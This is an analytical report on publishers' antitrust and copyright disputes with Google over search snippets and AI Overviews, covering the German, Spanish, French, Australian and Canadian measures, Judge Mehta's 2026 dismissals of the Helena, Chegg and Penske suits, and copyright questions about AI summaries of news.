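Yelp eventually sued Google in August 2024, three weeks after Judge Mehta's monopoly ruling. Its main complaint is that Google puts its own local results in a box above everyone else's. Yelp alleges that Google has monopolised or tried to monopolise local search and local search advertising.

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen let most of that part of the case proceed in April 2025. She dismissed a claim that Google ties local results to general search, but allowed Yelp to try again. Yelp had brought the claim too late, since Google introduced the design in 2007 and the time limit is four years. She also found no sign that Google coerced anyone, because its terms of service may oblige users to see its local results but not to use them. She compared Google to a shop that makes customers walk past other goods to collect a purchase. By Yelp's own figures, 70% of clicks still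 went to sites that Google does not own.

Other parts of the ruling were more encouraging for publishers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Google's argument that tying a free service is never unlawful, because Google earns money from searches in other ways. The court also accepted that local results could be a separate product from general search. Penske would need to establish both points for its claim that Google ties AI Overviews to search.

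Yelp rewrote the tying claim, and in October 2025 van Keulen let it proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yelp Advances Tying Claim in Google Search Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). On June 30, 2026, she ruled that Google may not dispute again Mehta's earlier findings about its general search monopoly. Daily Journal's *Yelp wins key ruling in Google antitrust suit* (2026) called this a significant procedural victory. Yelp still has to prove that Google abused that power in local search, which Mehta did not consider. Google denies doing so and, PYMNTS reports, points to new competition from AI search services. By mid-2026 the case was moving towards trial.

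Yelp competes with Google for people looking for a restaurant, so it can argue that Google shut out a rival. That argument is harder for a newspaper publisher to make, because Google doesn't publish a newspaper.

### Germany's right to refuse

German newspaper publishers asked for a new right instead of bringing a case under existing law. A statute in force from August 2013 gave them control for one year over commercial online use of their articles by search engines and similar services. It exempted single words and "the smallest" text extracts but did not say how long the extracts could be. A publisher could forbid Google to show a snippet or charge Google for showing it, but Google did not have to show one.

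Google asked publishers for permission to keep them in Google News without payment, and most agreed. Several large companies, including Axel Springer and Burda, instead assigned their rights to VG Media, which licenses content for its members. In June 2014 VG Media published a tariff of 11% of the revenue that search engines earned from the extracts. It also asked the Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, to act against Google for refusing to pay. That August the office declined to open proceedings, saying the complaint did not give it sufficient grounds for suspicion.

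Google then announced it would show only headlines and links for VG Media's members, with no extracts or small pictures. Just before the change took effect in October, VG Media gave Google a free licence on behalf of most of them. It said its members could not withstand the loss of traffic.

Axel Springer held out with four of its sites, including that of the newspaper *Die Welt*. After two weeks it reported that visits from Google Search had fallen by almost 40% and visits from Google News by almost 80%, and it too gave in. Google had still shown the sites' headlines and links, but many readers went elsewhere without the sentence or two of text and the picture. They had alternatives because *Der Spiegel*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and other large titles had never joined VG Media.

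The Federal Cartel Office closed the matter in September 2015. It considered that even a dominant company may show less to avoid a legal risk, and that competition law did not oblige Google to buy rights it did not want. VG Media continued a civil suit over payment until September 2019, when the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany should have notified the European Commission of the draft law. Because Germany had not done so, nobody could enforce the law.

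### Spain's compulsory fee

Spanish legislators tried to prevent free licences with a law that took effect in January 2015. News aggregators could show short extracts without permission but had to pay for them, and publishers could not waive the fee, even if they were small sites that wanted the visits and didn't care about the money.

Google closed Google News in Spain on December 16, 2014, two weeks before the law took effect. The company said the service carried no advertising and could not support the fee. The Spanish newspaper association, which had campaigned for the payment, then asked the government to stop the closure. Google's ordinary search engine continued to list Spanish newspapers.

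The economists Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál compared people who had used Google News with similar people who had not. They found that after the closure, the Google News users viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers bore most of the loss, while large ones saw no significant change. That may help explain why the big newspapers had been willing to risk the closure.

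In November 2021, Spain replaced the compulsory fee with the EU's press publishers' right, which lets each publisher decide its own terms. Google reopened Google News in Spain in June 2022.

### The press publishers' right and the French orders

The EU created the press publishers' right in Article 15 of its 2019 copyright directive. For two years after publication, a publisher may authorise or forbid the online use of its articles by companies such as search engines and news aggregators, and journalists must receive a share of what it earns. The right doesn't cover links, individual words or "very short extracts", and the directive doesn't set a word limit for these extracts. To use the right, a publisher doesn't have to prove that each freelancer assigned it the rights to an article, as it often must under copyright.

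The right gave publishers about as much bargaining power as the German law had. France was the first country to adopt it, effective October 24, 2019. A month earlier, Google had announced that it would stop showing extracts and pictures from European press sites in France unless the sites permitted it, and that it would not pay. Publishers could give permission with `max-snippet` and related tags, which Google had introduced the same week, and most did so without being paid.

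Google had so far acted in France as it had in Germany, but the French competition authority reached a different conclusion from the German one. In April 2020, after complaints from newspaper and magazine associations and AFP, it found that Google had probably abused a dominant position. Search engines supplied between 26% and 90% of the visits that 32 French titles received from other sites, so the publishers could not risk losing their extracts. In the authority's view, Google had used that dependence to impose a price of zero on all publishers, without assessing the value of any publisher's content, and had defeated the purpose of the new law.

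The authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith with any publisher or news agency that asked, to make an offer within three months, and to cover the period back to October 2019. During the talks, Google could not change how it indexed, ranked or displayed the publisher's articles. This condition removed the threat that had defeated Axel Springer, because a French publisher could now ask for money without losing its extracts. The Paris Court of Appeal largely upheld the order in October 2020.

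In July 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for negotiating in bad faith. Google had steered the talks towards Showcase, a new product in which publishers choose articles for display, and had treated payment for ordinary search extracts as a minor part of it. When calculating payment, it had counted only the advertising revenue directly linked to press content, although articles also attract users whose searches earn Google money in other ways. It had also refused to discuss payment for news agency stories that appeared in other companies' publications. The authority gave Google two months to make proper offers or face fines of up to €900,000 a day.

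In June 2022 the authority accepted commitments from Google that were binding for five years. Google agreed to give publishers the data they needed to judge an offer, to accept arbitration if the two sides could not agree on a sum, and to let an independent trustee monitor the process. It also dropped its appeal against the fine.

The authority fined Google another €250 million in March 2024 for breaking four of the seven commitments. Part of the decision concerned Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini. Google had used articles from publishers and agencies to train the underlying model without telling them or the authority. Until it launched Google-Extended in September 2023, Google also gave them no way to refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared in Search and its other services. Google did not contest the facts and said it wanted to move on.

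The authority punished Google for concealing its use of articles in an AI service, which publishers needed to know about in order to negotiate. The concealment was a breach whether or not the press publishers' right covers such use, a question the authority did not decide. The decision is therefore a stronger precedent on disclosure than on payment for AI.

By then Google had agreements with 280 French publishers, covering more than 450 publications, and said it paid them tens of millions of euros a year. The two fines totaled €750 million, which went to the French state rather than to the publishers.

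### Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada based their laws on bargaining rather than a new form of copyright. Australia's parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021. Under the code, the treasurer may designate a platform, which must then bargain with registered news businesses. If they cannot agree, each side submits a final offer and a panel picks one. An extreme offer will probably lose, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers.

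While the bill was pending, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week. The government agreed to consider existing deals before designating any company. Google and Facebook then signed more than 30 agreements with news businesses, and the government designated neither company. Rod Sims, who designed the code as head of the competition authority, has estimated that the agreements are worth more than A$200 million a year. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check his figure or tell how much of the money pays for extracts.

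The arrangement's weakness became clear in March 2024, when Meta said it would not renew its deals. The government could still designate Meta, but Meta could respond by removing news altogether. In December 2024 the government proposed a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, but could reduce by paying publishers.

Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023 and required the largest platforms to bargain with news organisations over links as well as extracts. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, so it had nothing to bargain over. Google threatened to do the same in search but reached an agreement with the government in November. It would pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single body that shares the money among news organisations, in exchange for being exempt from bargaining with each of them.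 The government had earlier estimated Google's obligation at about C$172 million.

### Did compulsion bring the money?

The results depended largely on what it would cost the platform to stop using the content.

| Measure | Easiest way to avoid paying | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's 2013 law | Show only headlines and links | Google cut extracts, and publishers licensed them for free |
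| Spain's 2014 law | Close the news service | Google closed it |
| France's 2020 order | Delay, since Google could not cut extracts during talks | Google paid, after a fine |
| Australia's 2021 code | Remove news from the platform | Google and Meta paid; Meta later declined to renew |
| Canada's 2023 law | Remove news from the platform | Google paid; Meta removed news |

Google could give up Google News in Spain because the service earned it little, but removing news links from its search engine in Canada would have made its main product worse. Meta decided it could do without news. An order to negotiate therefore helps a publisher most when the platform needs the content, or when the authority forbids the platform from retaliating during the talks, as the French authority did.

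The best evidence against this account is Google's early licence for Yelp's reviews, which no regulator ordered. Google paid for them when it had few reviews of its own, much as AI companies without a search engine have paid for articles. Two other examples are weaker. Google licensed AFP's stories without a regulator's order, but AFP had sued first. In October 2020 Google promised publishers worldwide $1 billion over three years for Showcase, but that was six months after the French order and while Australia was drafting its code.

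German publishers also obtained some money, without an order like the one in France. Germany adopted the EU right in 2021, and in October 2023 Google agreed to pay Corint Media, the successor to VG Media, €3.2 million a year on a provisional basis. That was less than 1% of the €420 million Corint had demanded for 2022.

The German episode weakens the case for collective bargaining as a remedy. VG Media's members refused together and still gave in, because readers could find the same news in publications outside the group. A law that merely lets publishers negotiate jointly would work only if nearly all of them took part.

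Google's monopoly doesn't fully explain why it paid publishers nothing for snippets. In 2014 several smaller German search services, including those of T-Online and GMX, dropped VG Media's publishers from their results rather than risk having to pay them. These services had far less power than Google and didn't pay either. VG Media then gave a free licence to Google alone, so the law left Google's smaller competitors worse off than Google.

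Google says extracts were worth more to publishers than to Google, which would make a free licence fair. The fall in Axel Springer's traffic fits that view. In a test that began in November 2024, Google removed European news publishers from the search results of 1% of users in eight EU countries. It reported that usage fell by less than 1% and that its advertising revenue did not measurably change, which also fits. But Google designed the test and had an interest in the result, and people might search less over time if they stopped finding news there. The French authority answered that a dominant company must still negotiate over the value, even if it turns out to be low.

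That defence is weaker for AI answers. Axel Springer lost readers because extracts had been bringing them in, whereas Agarwal and Sen found that few clicks came from the links inside AI Overviews. A publisher that could refuse the overview and keep its ordinary extract would give up much less than Axel Springer did. The CMA and the European Commission have since begun examining whether publishers can do that in practice.

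## Why US antitrust suits over AI Overviews have failed so far

Judge Amit Mehta dismissed all three US antitrust suits over AI Overviews in 2026, before any reached the evidence-gathering stage. He ruled against Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers on March 20 and against Chegg and Penske Media on September 30. Mehta had already found in 2024 that Google held an unlawful monopoly in search, so the remaining question was whether Google had used its dominance against the publishers in a way the Sherman Act forbids. He did not think publishers bought anything from Google or that Google had ever agreed to send them visitors.

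The same judge dismissed all three cases, so the dismissals are weaker evidence of how other courts would rule than decisions by three different judges would be. Other federal trial judges may disagree with him, and an appeals court could overrule him.

### What each claim required

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, but doesn't have to accept the plaintiff's legal labels for those facts. For example, the judge accepts a publisher's allegation that it lost half its visits from Google, but may ask what the publisher paid for those visits if it alleges that it "purchases" them.

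The publishers' main claims each lacked something different.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | What Mehta found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful monopoly in general search (Helena) | Monopoly power, conduct that wins or keeps it by shutting out rivals, and antitrust injury | Antitrust injury |
| Monopoly or attempted monopoly in online news (Helena) | Monopoly power in that market, or a dangerous probability of getting it, and conduct that shuts out rivals | Monopoly power |
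| Reciprocal dealing (Chegg and Penske) | An agreement in which each side buys from the other | The agreement |
| Tying publishers' content to search traffic (all three) | A seller that makes its customers buy a second, separate product | In Helena, a second purchase; in the later cases, a condition attached to traffic |
| Tying AI Overviews to Google Search (Penske, and Helena in a late revision) | The same | A separate product |
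| Attempted monopoly (the September cases) | A clearly defined market that the defendant is close to monopolising | The clearly defined market |

### Why publishers could not sue over the search market

A company that loses money because of an antitrust violation can't always sue over it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in the Helena case, Judge Mehta explained that a private plaintiff must take part in the market where the defendant restrained competition and suffer its injury there. The two newspaper companies argued that they took part in the search market as suppliers to Google and as its customers.

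As suppliers, the publishers provided articles for Google's index. Courts let suppliers sue over some antitrust violations but not others. If one supermarket chain unlawfully drives its competitors out of a town, a dairy that sold milk to those competitors loses money, but courts treat the shoppers and the failed supermarkets as the proper plaintiffs because the harm to competition was in the grocery market. If the supermarkets instead agree among themselves to pay less for milk, the dairy is the direct victim and may sue.

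Mehta put the newspapers in the first situation. They mostly complained that Google had kept other search engines weak, which harms searchers and the rival engines. As news publishers, the newspapers themselves lost profits and licence fees and faced higher costs, but Mehta held that this harm was too indirect.

The newspapers also alleged that they could have bargained for better terms if they had had several strong search engines to choose from. That sounds more like the complaint of a supplier that gets a poor price because too few buyers compete for its product. Mehta read it as another complaint about weak competition among search engines for users. He noted that the newspapers' brief did little more than assert that suppliers can sometimes sue. A plaintiff that built its case on Google's power as a buyer might get a different ruling.

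This rule explains why Mehta's own 2024 ruling helped the newspapers so little. One of their claims challenged the agreement that made Google the default search engine on Apple's devices. Mehta had already found that Google's default deals broke the law, but he dismissed the claim without reaching its merits because the newspapers' injury was in the wrong market.

The newspapers' other theory was that they were Google's customers and paid for search visits with articles. Mehta saw a contradiction, because if visits were Google's payment for the articles, the newspapers could not also be buying the visits.

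This objection is weaker than it looks, because each side in a barter both buys and sells. A farmer who swaps eggs for flour has sold eggs and bought flour, and the flour is both the purchase and the payment. Mehta's second objection, that the newspapers had not alleged any actual barter, written or spoken, was stronger. They had also called themselves "unwitting suppliers", which does not fit with having made a deal. He concluded only that, on the facts they alleged, Google copies pages for free from sites that leave them open "in the hope" that searchers will click.

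### The 66% share of online news

The newspapers compete in online news, so a claim about that market avoided the problem of injury. But they had to show that Google had monopoly power there, meaning the power to control prices or shut out competitors. They alleged that Google had 66% of the market.

To get this figure, the newspapers added up all US visits to 215 "news sites" between March 2023 and March 2024. The list included Reddit, Facebook, TikTok, Google and YouTube. Google and YouTube together had 767.8 billion visits, about 340 billion of them to YouTube. The newspapers counted every visit to these sites as a visit for news, even if someone was watching an old music video on YouTube or looking for the best cookies in Washington on Reddit. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The figure also included visits to Google's Gemini chatbot, but apparently left out people who read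 the *New York Times* or CNN in an app.

The newspapers replied that Google's lead was large enough to survive any correction, but their own numbers don't support this. If the 767.8 billion visits to Google and YouTube were 66% of the total, the other sites had about 396 billion. If one in ten visits to Google and YouTube was for news, and every visit to the other sites was, Google's share of news visits would be about 16%. This calculation is unfair to the newspapers, because plenty of people visit Facebook and Reddit for other reasons, but it shows that the result depends on the share of visits that were for news, which the newspapers never supplied.

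Even if the share was right, a company with a large share has no monopoly power if competitors can easily enter the market, and the newspapers had said in their complaint that it was "relatively easy to enter the online news market". Mehta contrasted their case with an earlier one about keyboard apps for Android phones. He had let a claim proceed in that case with less data than he would have liked, but the plaintiff had at least compared downloads of Google's keyboard with downloads of its rivals.

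The judge assumed, without deciding, that online news is a market for antitrust purposes, and dismissed the claim anyway. Another publisher could therefore try again with better figures, but helpful ones would be hard to find. Google writes no news stories of its own, and counting only people who read news on its pages would probably give it a much smaller share.

### Why AI Overviews were not a tied product

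Tying means refusing to supply one product unless the buyer also takes a second. In their brief, the newspapers described the tie differently than in their complaint, and admitted that their lawyers had "inartfully pled" the first version. Mehta considered the new version, although he didn't have to, because a plaintiff can't rewrite its complaint in a brief. He also considered a third version that he thought the newspapers might have meant.

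The publishers originally alleged that Google supplied search traffic only to those that let it republish their news and train AI on it. Mehta answered that a tie forces a customer to buy two things, but here the publishers were supplying the second, news content, and Google was the buyer if anyone was. He cited the leading US antitrust treatise, which treats this kind of demand as hard bargaining rather than tying.

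In the revised version, the newspapers alleged that Google tied AI Overviews to its search engine. The law treats two things as separate products if enough people want one without the other for a company to sell them separately. Mehta found it hard to imagine separate demand for one kind of result on Google's page. If AI Overviews were a separate product, he wrote, "then so is potentially every other type of search result Google delivers." The newspapers had also weakened their argument by listing AI Overviews in their complaint as a search feature, next to featured snippets.

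His reasoning is hard to reconcile with another judge's ruling in Yelp's California case, which accepted that Google's local results could be a separate product from general search even though they also appear on Google's results page. The two rulings may be consistent because people went to Yelp and similar sites for restaurant reviews long before Google had a box for them, which is evidence of separate demand. But people also go to ChatGPT and Perplexity for AI answers. If that counts as demand for AI answers apart from search, the question seems too close to settle before anyone has gathered evidence.

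Mehta partly agreed with this view in a footnote. He wrote that the Gemini chatbot "may very well be a separate product", because it doesn't appear on the results page, Google launched it to compete with ChatGPT, and people use chatbots for some things they don't use search engines for. But he went on to hold that the tying claim would fail even if the second product was Gemini, since publishers don't buy Gemini and receive no traffic from it. Given that holding, PPC Land probably overstated the footnote's importance when it suggested that the footnote could matter more than the dismissal.

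The footnote may matter more for AI Mode, which the opinion does not analyse. Mehta distinguished AI Overviews from Gemini partly because AI Overviews is not a chatbot. AI Mode works like a chatbot, as Gemini does, but is part of Google Search, as AI Overviews is. Many people dropped out of the AI Mode group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which is some evidence of demand for search without AI Mode. The test for separate products is whether such demand exists.

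According to another footnote, Google's use of news content did not stop anyone else from using it. Bing and DuckDuckGo could copy the same articles, so Google had not cut its rivals off from something they needed. The newspapers had not argued otherwise.

Mehta also rejected claims about Google's purchases of Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and DeepMind in 2014. He wrote that the purchases might have harmed competition, but the limit for seeking damages is four years. The newspapers argued that the four-year period restarted when Google put AI features into these products. He replied that if a new feature could restart it, no merger would be safe from a lawsuit. Because no claim of a violation remained, he had no basis for the orders the newspapers wanted, which included a right to opt out of AI Overviews without a lower ranking and a requirement that Google share chatbot training data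 with rivals.

### An expectation is not an agreement

Google's motions to dismiss the Chegg and Penske suits were still pending before the same judge. On May 4 the two companies asked him to hear oral argument, saying that their claims differed from Helena's "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026). MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument* (2026) reports that he denied the request the next day, calling it "unnecessary" and saying that he would schedule argument if he needed it. He issued his written decision on September 30.

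Mehta had told the newspapers that they were describing an exchange rather than a tie. Unlike the newspapers, Chegg and Penske had made this exchange their main claim from the start, under its proper name, reciprocal dealing. So the objection that publishers weren't buying two products did not defeat their case. Penske had also collected Google's own statements about a "fundamental fair exchange" with the web.

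*Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (Whitford, 2025) reports that Google argued in November 2025 that neither company had alleged the agreement that a reciprocal dealing claim requires. Mehta agreed, writing that the plaintiffs had described only an "expectation" that Google would send them traffic if they made their content available for free. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he continued. "It is simply how a general search engine works" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

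Penske relied on *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965), a more ordinary case of reciprocal dealing. A large food company had bought a maker of dried onion and garlic. Food processors that wanted to keep selling to the parent company then had a reason to buy their onion and garlic from its new subsidiary, and the parent encouraged them to. Each side was clearly a paying customer of the other, whereas publishers and Google had no invoices showing similar purchases from each other.

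The tying claims failed too. Singh (2026) explains in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* that Mehta found no condition attached to search traffic, because Google promises no particular amount of it, however much content a publisher provides. Penske's claim that Google tied AI Overviews to Search failed for the same reason as Helena's, which was that the court considered the two to be one product.

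The companies had also accused Google of attempting to gain a monopoly. This claim failed because they had defined the market too vaguely, according to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), an article in a Japanese media trade publication. According to the same article, the case ended without a decision on the state-law claims.

One of those was Penske's claim for unjust enrichment, which asks a defendant to give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Google had argued that this claim required fraud, coercion or a mistaken transfer, according to The Fashion Law. When a federal judge dismisses the federal claims and leaves the state claims undecided, the plaintiff can usually take the state claims to a state court. Penske would probably face the same preemption argument there as Genius, which lost on it after also suing Google for unjust enrichment over copied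 text.

Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to creators whose work Google repurposes without paying, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*. But he said that antitrust law could not stand in for lawmakers' power to deal with the economic harm that innovation may cause. He did not say that Congress should act. As Singh writes, he rejected the particular theories in front of him, "not every possible theory of harm." He gave AI Overviews no general exemption from antitrust law, although some news coverage came close to saying he did.

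Chegg and Penske can appeal, normally by giving notice within 30 days of the final judgment. No appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

### Can a standing practice be a bargain?

The September cases lacked an agreement, and the reasoning on that point is the easiest to attack. People can make agreements through their conduct as well as by signing something. Someone who sits down in a barber's chair has agreed to pay for the haircut, even if neither person mentions a price. For more than twenty years, publishers left their pages open to Googlebot and Google sent them readers. Google called this an exchange when that suited it. A court could treat that history as a bargain whose terms both sides understood.

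If reciprocal dealing requires a definite promise, the most powerful company also has an incentive never to make one, because it can then avoid the rule. A company with many competitors often has to put its terms in writing to win business, but one with 89% of the market can post its rules on a help page and let everyone else adapt.

Google's best reply is that a bargain needs terms, and nobody can say what the terms were here, such as how many visits Google owed *Rolling Stone* for an article. If it owed some fair number, any ranking update that moved the magazine down the page would be a breach, and judges would end up supervising Google's rankings.

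Publishers could answer with a narrower claim about what Google shows in search results, which Google controls, unlike the number of people who click. In May 2024, a publisher could not stay out of AI Overviews without losing its ordinary extract in those results. That is a condition in the everyday sense, and it involves no promise about visits. Chegg and Penske instead described Google's side of the exchange as referral traffic, which left them open to the objection that Google never guarantees any.

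Even the narrower version has to overcome *United States v. Colgate* (1919), in which the Supreme Court held that a company may generally announce its terms in advance and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't follow them. A customer who follows the terms has not necessarily made an agreement in the antitrust sense. The rule doesn't protect a monopolist whose terms shut out its rivals, because Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers companies that act alone. Under Section 2, the publishers wouldn't have to prove an agreement, but they would have to show how Google gained or protected a monopoly through its terms.

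They might then turn to *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), the closest precedent for holding a monopolist liable for ending a settled practice. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it, partly because the company had no good business reason to give up sales it had previously made willingly.

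The comparison with *Aspen* helps publishers in one respect, because the Court cared that the two companies had cooperated voluntarily for a long time. In most other respects it favours Google. The fourth mountain competed directly with the other three, and the joint ticket was a real product with a price and a formula for sharing the revenue. Google also has an obvious business reason to offer AI Overviews, because it thinks searchers like them. Google has defended its conduct as a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms, according to Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*. The Supreme Court has since described *Aspen* as close to the outer limit of what Section 2 forbids, so a trial judge would be reluctant to extend it.

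### The comparison with Microsoft's browser

The ruling that AI Overviews are part of Search can be compared with *United States v. Microsoft*, the most famous case about a monopolist that built one product into another. In the 1990s, Microsoft included its browser, Internet Explorer, in Windows, which ran on most personal computers, and left the browser out of the Windows tool for removing programs. The US government and a group of states sued. The federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind Mehta, decided the case in 2001. Mehta cited it several times in *Helena*.

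Critics of his ruling can draw two points from the Microsoft case. First, building one product into another does not by itself make them a single product. The court looked at whether people wanted browsers separately, and they did, because many used Netscape. Second, Microsoft's treatment of the removal tool resembles Penske's complaint that Google offers no way to use its search engine without AI Overviews.

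But the government did not win its tying claim on appeal. The trial judge had treated the combination as automatically unlawful. The appeals court overturned that ruling and called for a fuller weighing of harms and benefits, because adding features to software often improves it. It warned that a test based on past demand could penalise the first company to combine two products in a useful way. The government then dropped the claim. Google could make the same argument about AI Overviews with some force, since search engines have always added new kinds of results.

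A court that followed *Microsoft* closely might therefore have reached the same result, but only after letting the publishers gather evidence. That would still have helped Penske a great deal, because it could then have demanded Google's logs.

Microsoft did lose on a different claim, that it had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly by holding back Netscape's browser. The browser threatened Windows because programmers might have written software to run in the browser, and users would then have cared less about which operating system they had.

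A magazine does not threaten Google's monopoly the way Netscape threatened Microsoft's. People won't stop using Google Search because they read Variety, so Google does not protect its search monopoly by taking Variety's readers. Companies that might replace Google Search, such as OpenAI and Perplexity, are in Netscape's position today. To use this part of *Microsoft*, a publisher would have to show that Google's free supply of articles keeps those companies weak. Penske alleged that rivals pay for content that Google gets for free. A lawsuit by one of those rivals would make the point more directly.

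### Google as a buyer

Singh thinks the publishers chose the wrong theory and proposes one based on monopsony, which is market power held by a buyer. Google takes publishers' pages to build its search index and to train and ground its AI, which she considers separate uses. Under her theory, Google ties together two things it acquires, because a publisher that wants to supply pages for the index has to supply them for AI as well.

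Mehta objected to the Helena plaintiffs that Google, if anyone, was the buyer. Singh's theory starts from that position, so this objection works in its favor. The theory also makes publishers more like the dairy whose customers have agreed to pay less for milk. Mehta accepts in his opinion that a supplier in that situation may suffer antitrust injury.

The theory still requires a purchase, or something a court will treat as one. Mehta wrote in *Helena* that Google generally doesn't pay for crawling, either in money or in traffic. That may be changing for AI. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) mentions a Google pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for their contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. If Google buys this content from some publishers, it is harder to say that it isn't a buyer. Google could reply that the pilot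 shows the market working without a court's help.

A plaintiff would also have to show that Google's power holds down the price publishers can charge. OpenAI, Amazon and others already license articles for AI, so Google is not the only customer for those rights. Its leverage comes from its search index, which has no comparable competitor. It is harder to establish what a search engine without that leverage would pay. In 2014, small German search services dropped publishers rather than risk a fee, which suggests that such a search engine might have paid nothing for short extracts, though the use of articles in AI answers could be worth more.

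By October 2026, publishers could use Google-Extended and the Search Console switch to refuse AI training and grounding and still appear in search results. Singh's claim that month that any publisher in Google's index must permit both was therefore also out of date. A new plaintiff could still seek damages for the period before those controls existed, but to get an order covering future conduct, it would have to show that the controls don't give publishers a real choice.

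### What the rulings leave open

Singh would like the government to bring the next case, arguing that the agencies are better equipped than publishers for a new kind of claim on this scale. The rule on antitrust injury that stopped the Helena plaintiffs applies to private plaintiffs, so the Justice Department could sue over harm to the search market without having suffered any loss itself. It can also demand documents from a company before it files a complaint, whereas Penske had to describe Google's conduct mostly from the outside.

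They would still have to prove harm to competition, and a case would take years. The last one began in 2020 and is not over. Google filed notice of an appeal against the monopoly ruling in January 2026 (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). Publishers and Yelp have both relied on that ruling to show Google's power. If Google wins the appeal, any later plaintiff may have to prove the search monopoly from the beginning.

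A competing search engine could easily show that it is part of the search market, but it would have to address Mehta's footnote about Bing and DuckDuckGo, which can copy the same public pages as Google. A company that pays for articles would be a better plaintiff if it could show that publishers charge it for rights they cannot withhold from Google, and that the extra cost keeps it from competing.

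Competition law outside the US puts much less weight on agreement. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair trading conditions, even if it acts alone. The French competition authority based its 2020 order against Google on publishers' dependence on the company, not on any promise of traffic. Under that approach, the lack of an agreement would not have ended the case.

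The dismissals also don't affect copyright claims, as Abu-Fadel points out. A publisher that sues for infringement doesn't have to define a market or prove that Google is a monopolist.

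## Whether an AI answer infringes the copyright in the pages it draws on

An AI answer generally doesn't infringe copyright if it reports an article's facts in new words, but it may infringe if it repeats the article's sentences or follows them closely. US judges and an adviser to the EU's highest court have all started from this rule, without saying exactly how closely an answer may follow an article's wording. The search company has usually copied the whole article before the model writes anything, and that copy is also at issue.

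### Copying before the answer

A search company may copy an article to train a model, copy it again to use as a source for an answer, and reproduce some of it in the answer. Copyright law treats these as separate acts.

Training data normally contain an article's full text, so AI companies rarely deny copying it. They argue that the copying was lawful, usually as fair use in the US. Publishers can't see the training data unless a court orders the company to disclose them.

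Grounding also involves copying, since the article's text has to reach the model. Copyright can cover copies that no reader sees, so a grounding copy might infringe even if the answer is a summary that does not. But the copy has to last long enough to count. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that programmes passing through a cable company's buffer for at most 1.2 seconds were not copies in the legal sense. An AI company could make the same argument about text that passes briefly through a model's input, but not about pages stored in a search index.

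Even specialists mix up grounding and training. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright* describes a hearing at which an EU court adviser interchangeably used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for grounding). According to the blog, a grounded answer may not draw on the training data at all.

### Facts, wording and structure

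Suppose a local paper publishes this invented report, and an AI system summarises it in one of two ways.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| The article | The Harl Island ferry has sunk twice, caught fire once and never, in 40 years, left on time. On Monday the council voted 6–3 to replace it with a £30 million bridge. Islanders who have spent decades complaining about the boat have begun complaining about the bridge. |
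| Facts-only summary | Harl Island's council voted 6–3 on Monday to build a £30 million bridge in place of the ferry, which has a poor safety record and often runs late. Some residents object. |
| Close summary | Harl Island's ferry has sunk twice, caught fire once and never left on time in 40 years. The council voted 6–3 on Monday to build a £30 million bridge instead. Islanders who complained about the boat for decades are now complaining about the bridge. |

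The facts-only summary repeats the vote, the price and the general state of the ferry, which are facts the newspaper doesn't own. The close summary changes some words but keeps the list of mishaps, the order of the report and the joke at the end. Another reporter could have opened with the vote and left out the joke, so these are the writer's own choices, which copyright can protect.

A US court would ask whether an AI summary is "substantially similar" to the protected parts of the article it draws on. The leading case on news summaries is *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), about a company that sold English abstracts of a Japanese newspaper's articles. The Second Circuit held that most of the abstracts in dispute infringed. It also said that reporting the same facts in a different arrangement, with different sentences and phrasing, does not infringe.

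The test gives publishers less protection than they want, because a summary that reports only the facts could spare readers a visit to the publisher's site just as one that closely follows the article could. A model might also produce the first kind of summary one day and the second the next, so a publisher has to prove infringement separately for each answer.

### The Cohere ruling

The most useful US ruling on AI summaries of news comes from a suit against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic*, Forbes and the *Guardian*, sued Cohere in New York in February 2025. They said its model, Command, gave users whole articles, long excerpts or "substitutive summaries", meaning summaries that replace the original.

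The publishers had unusually good evidence of grounding because Command had a panel, called Under the Hood, that showed the documents behind each answer. According to the complaint, users could open full copies of articles there, including paywalled ones. Google shows links to its sources but not the text it gave the model.

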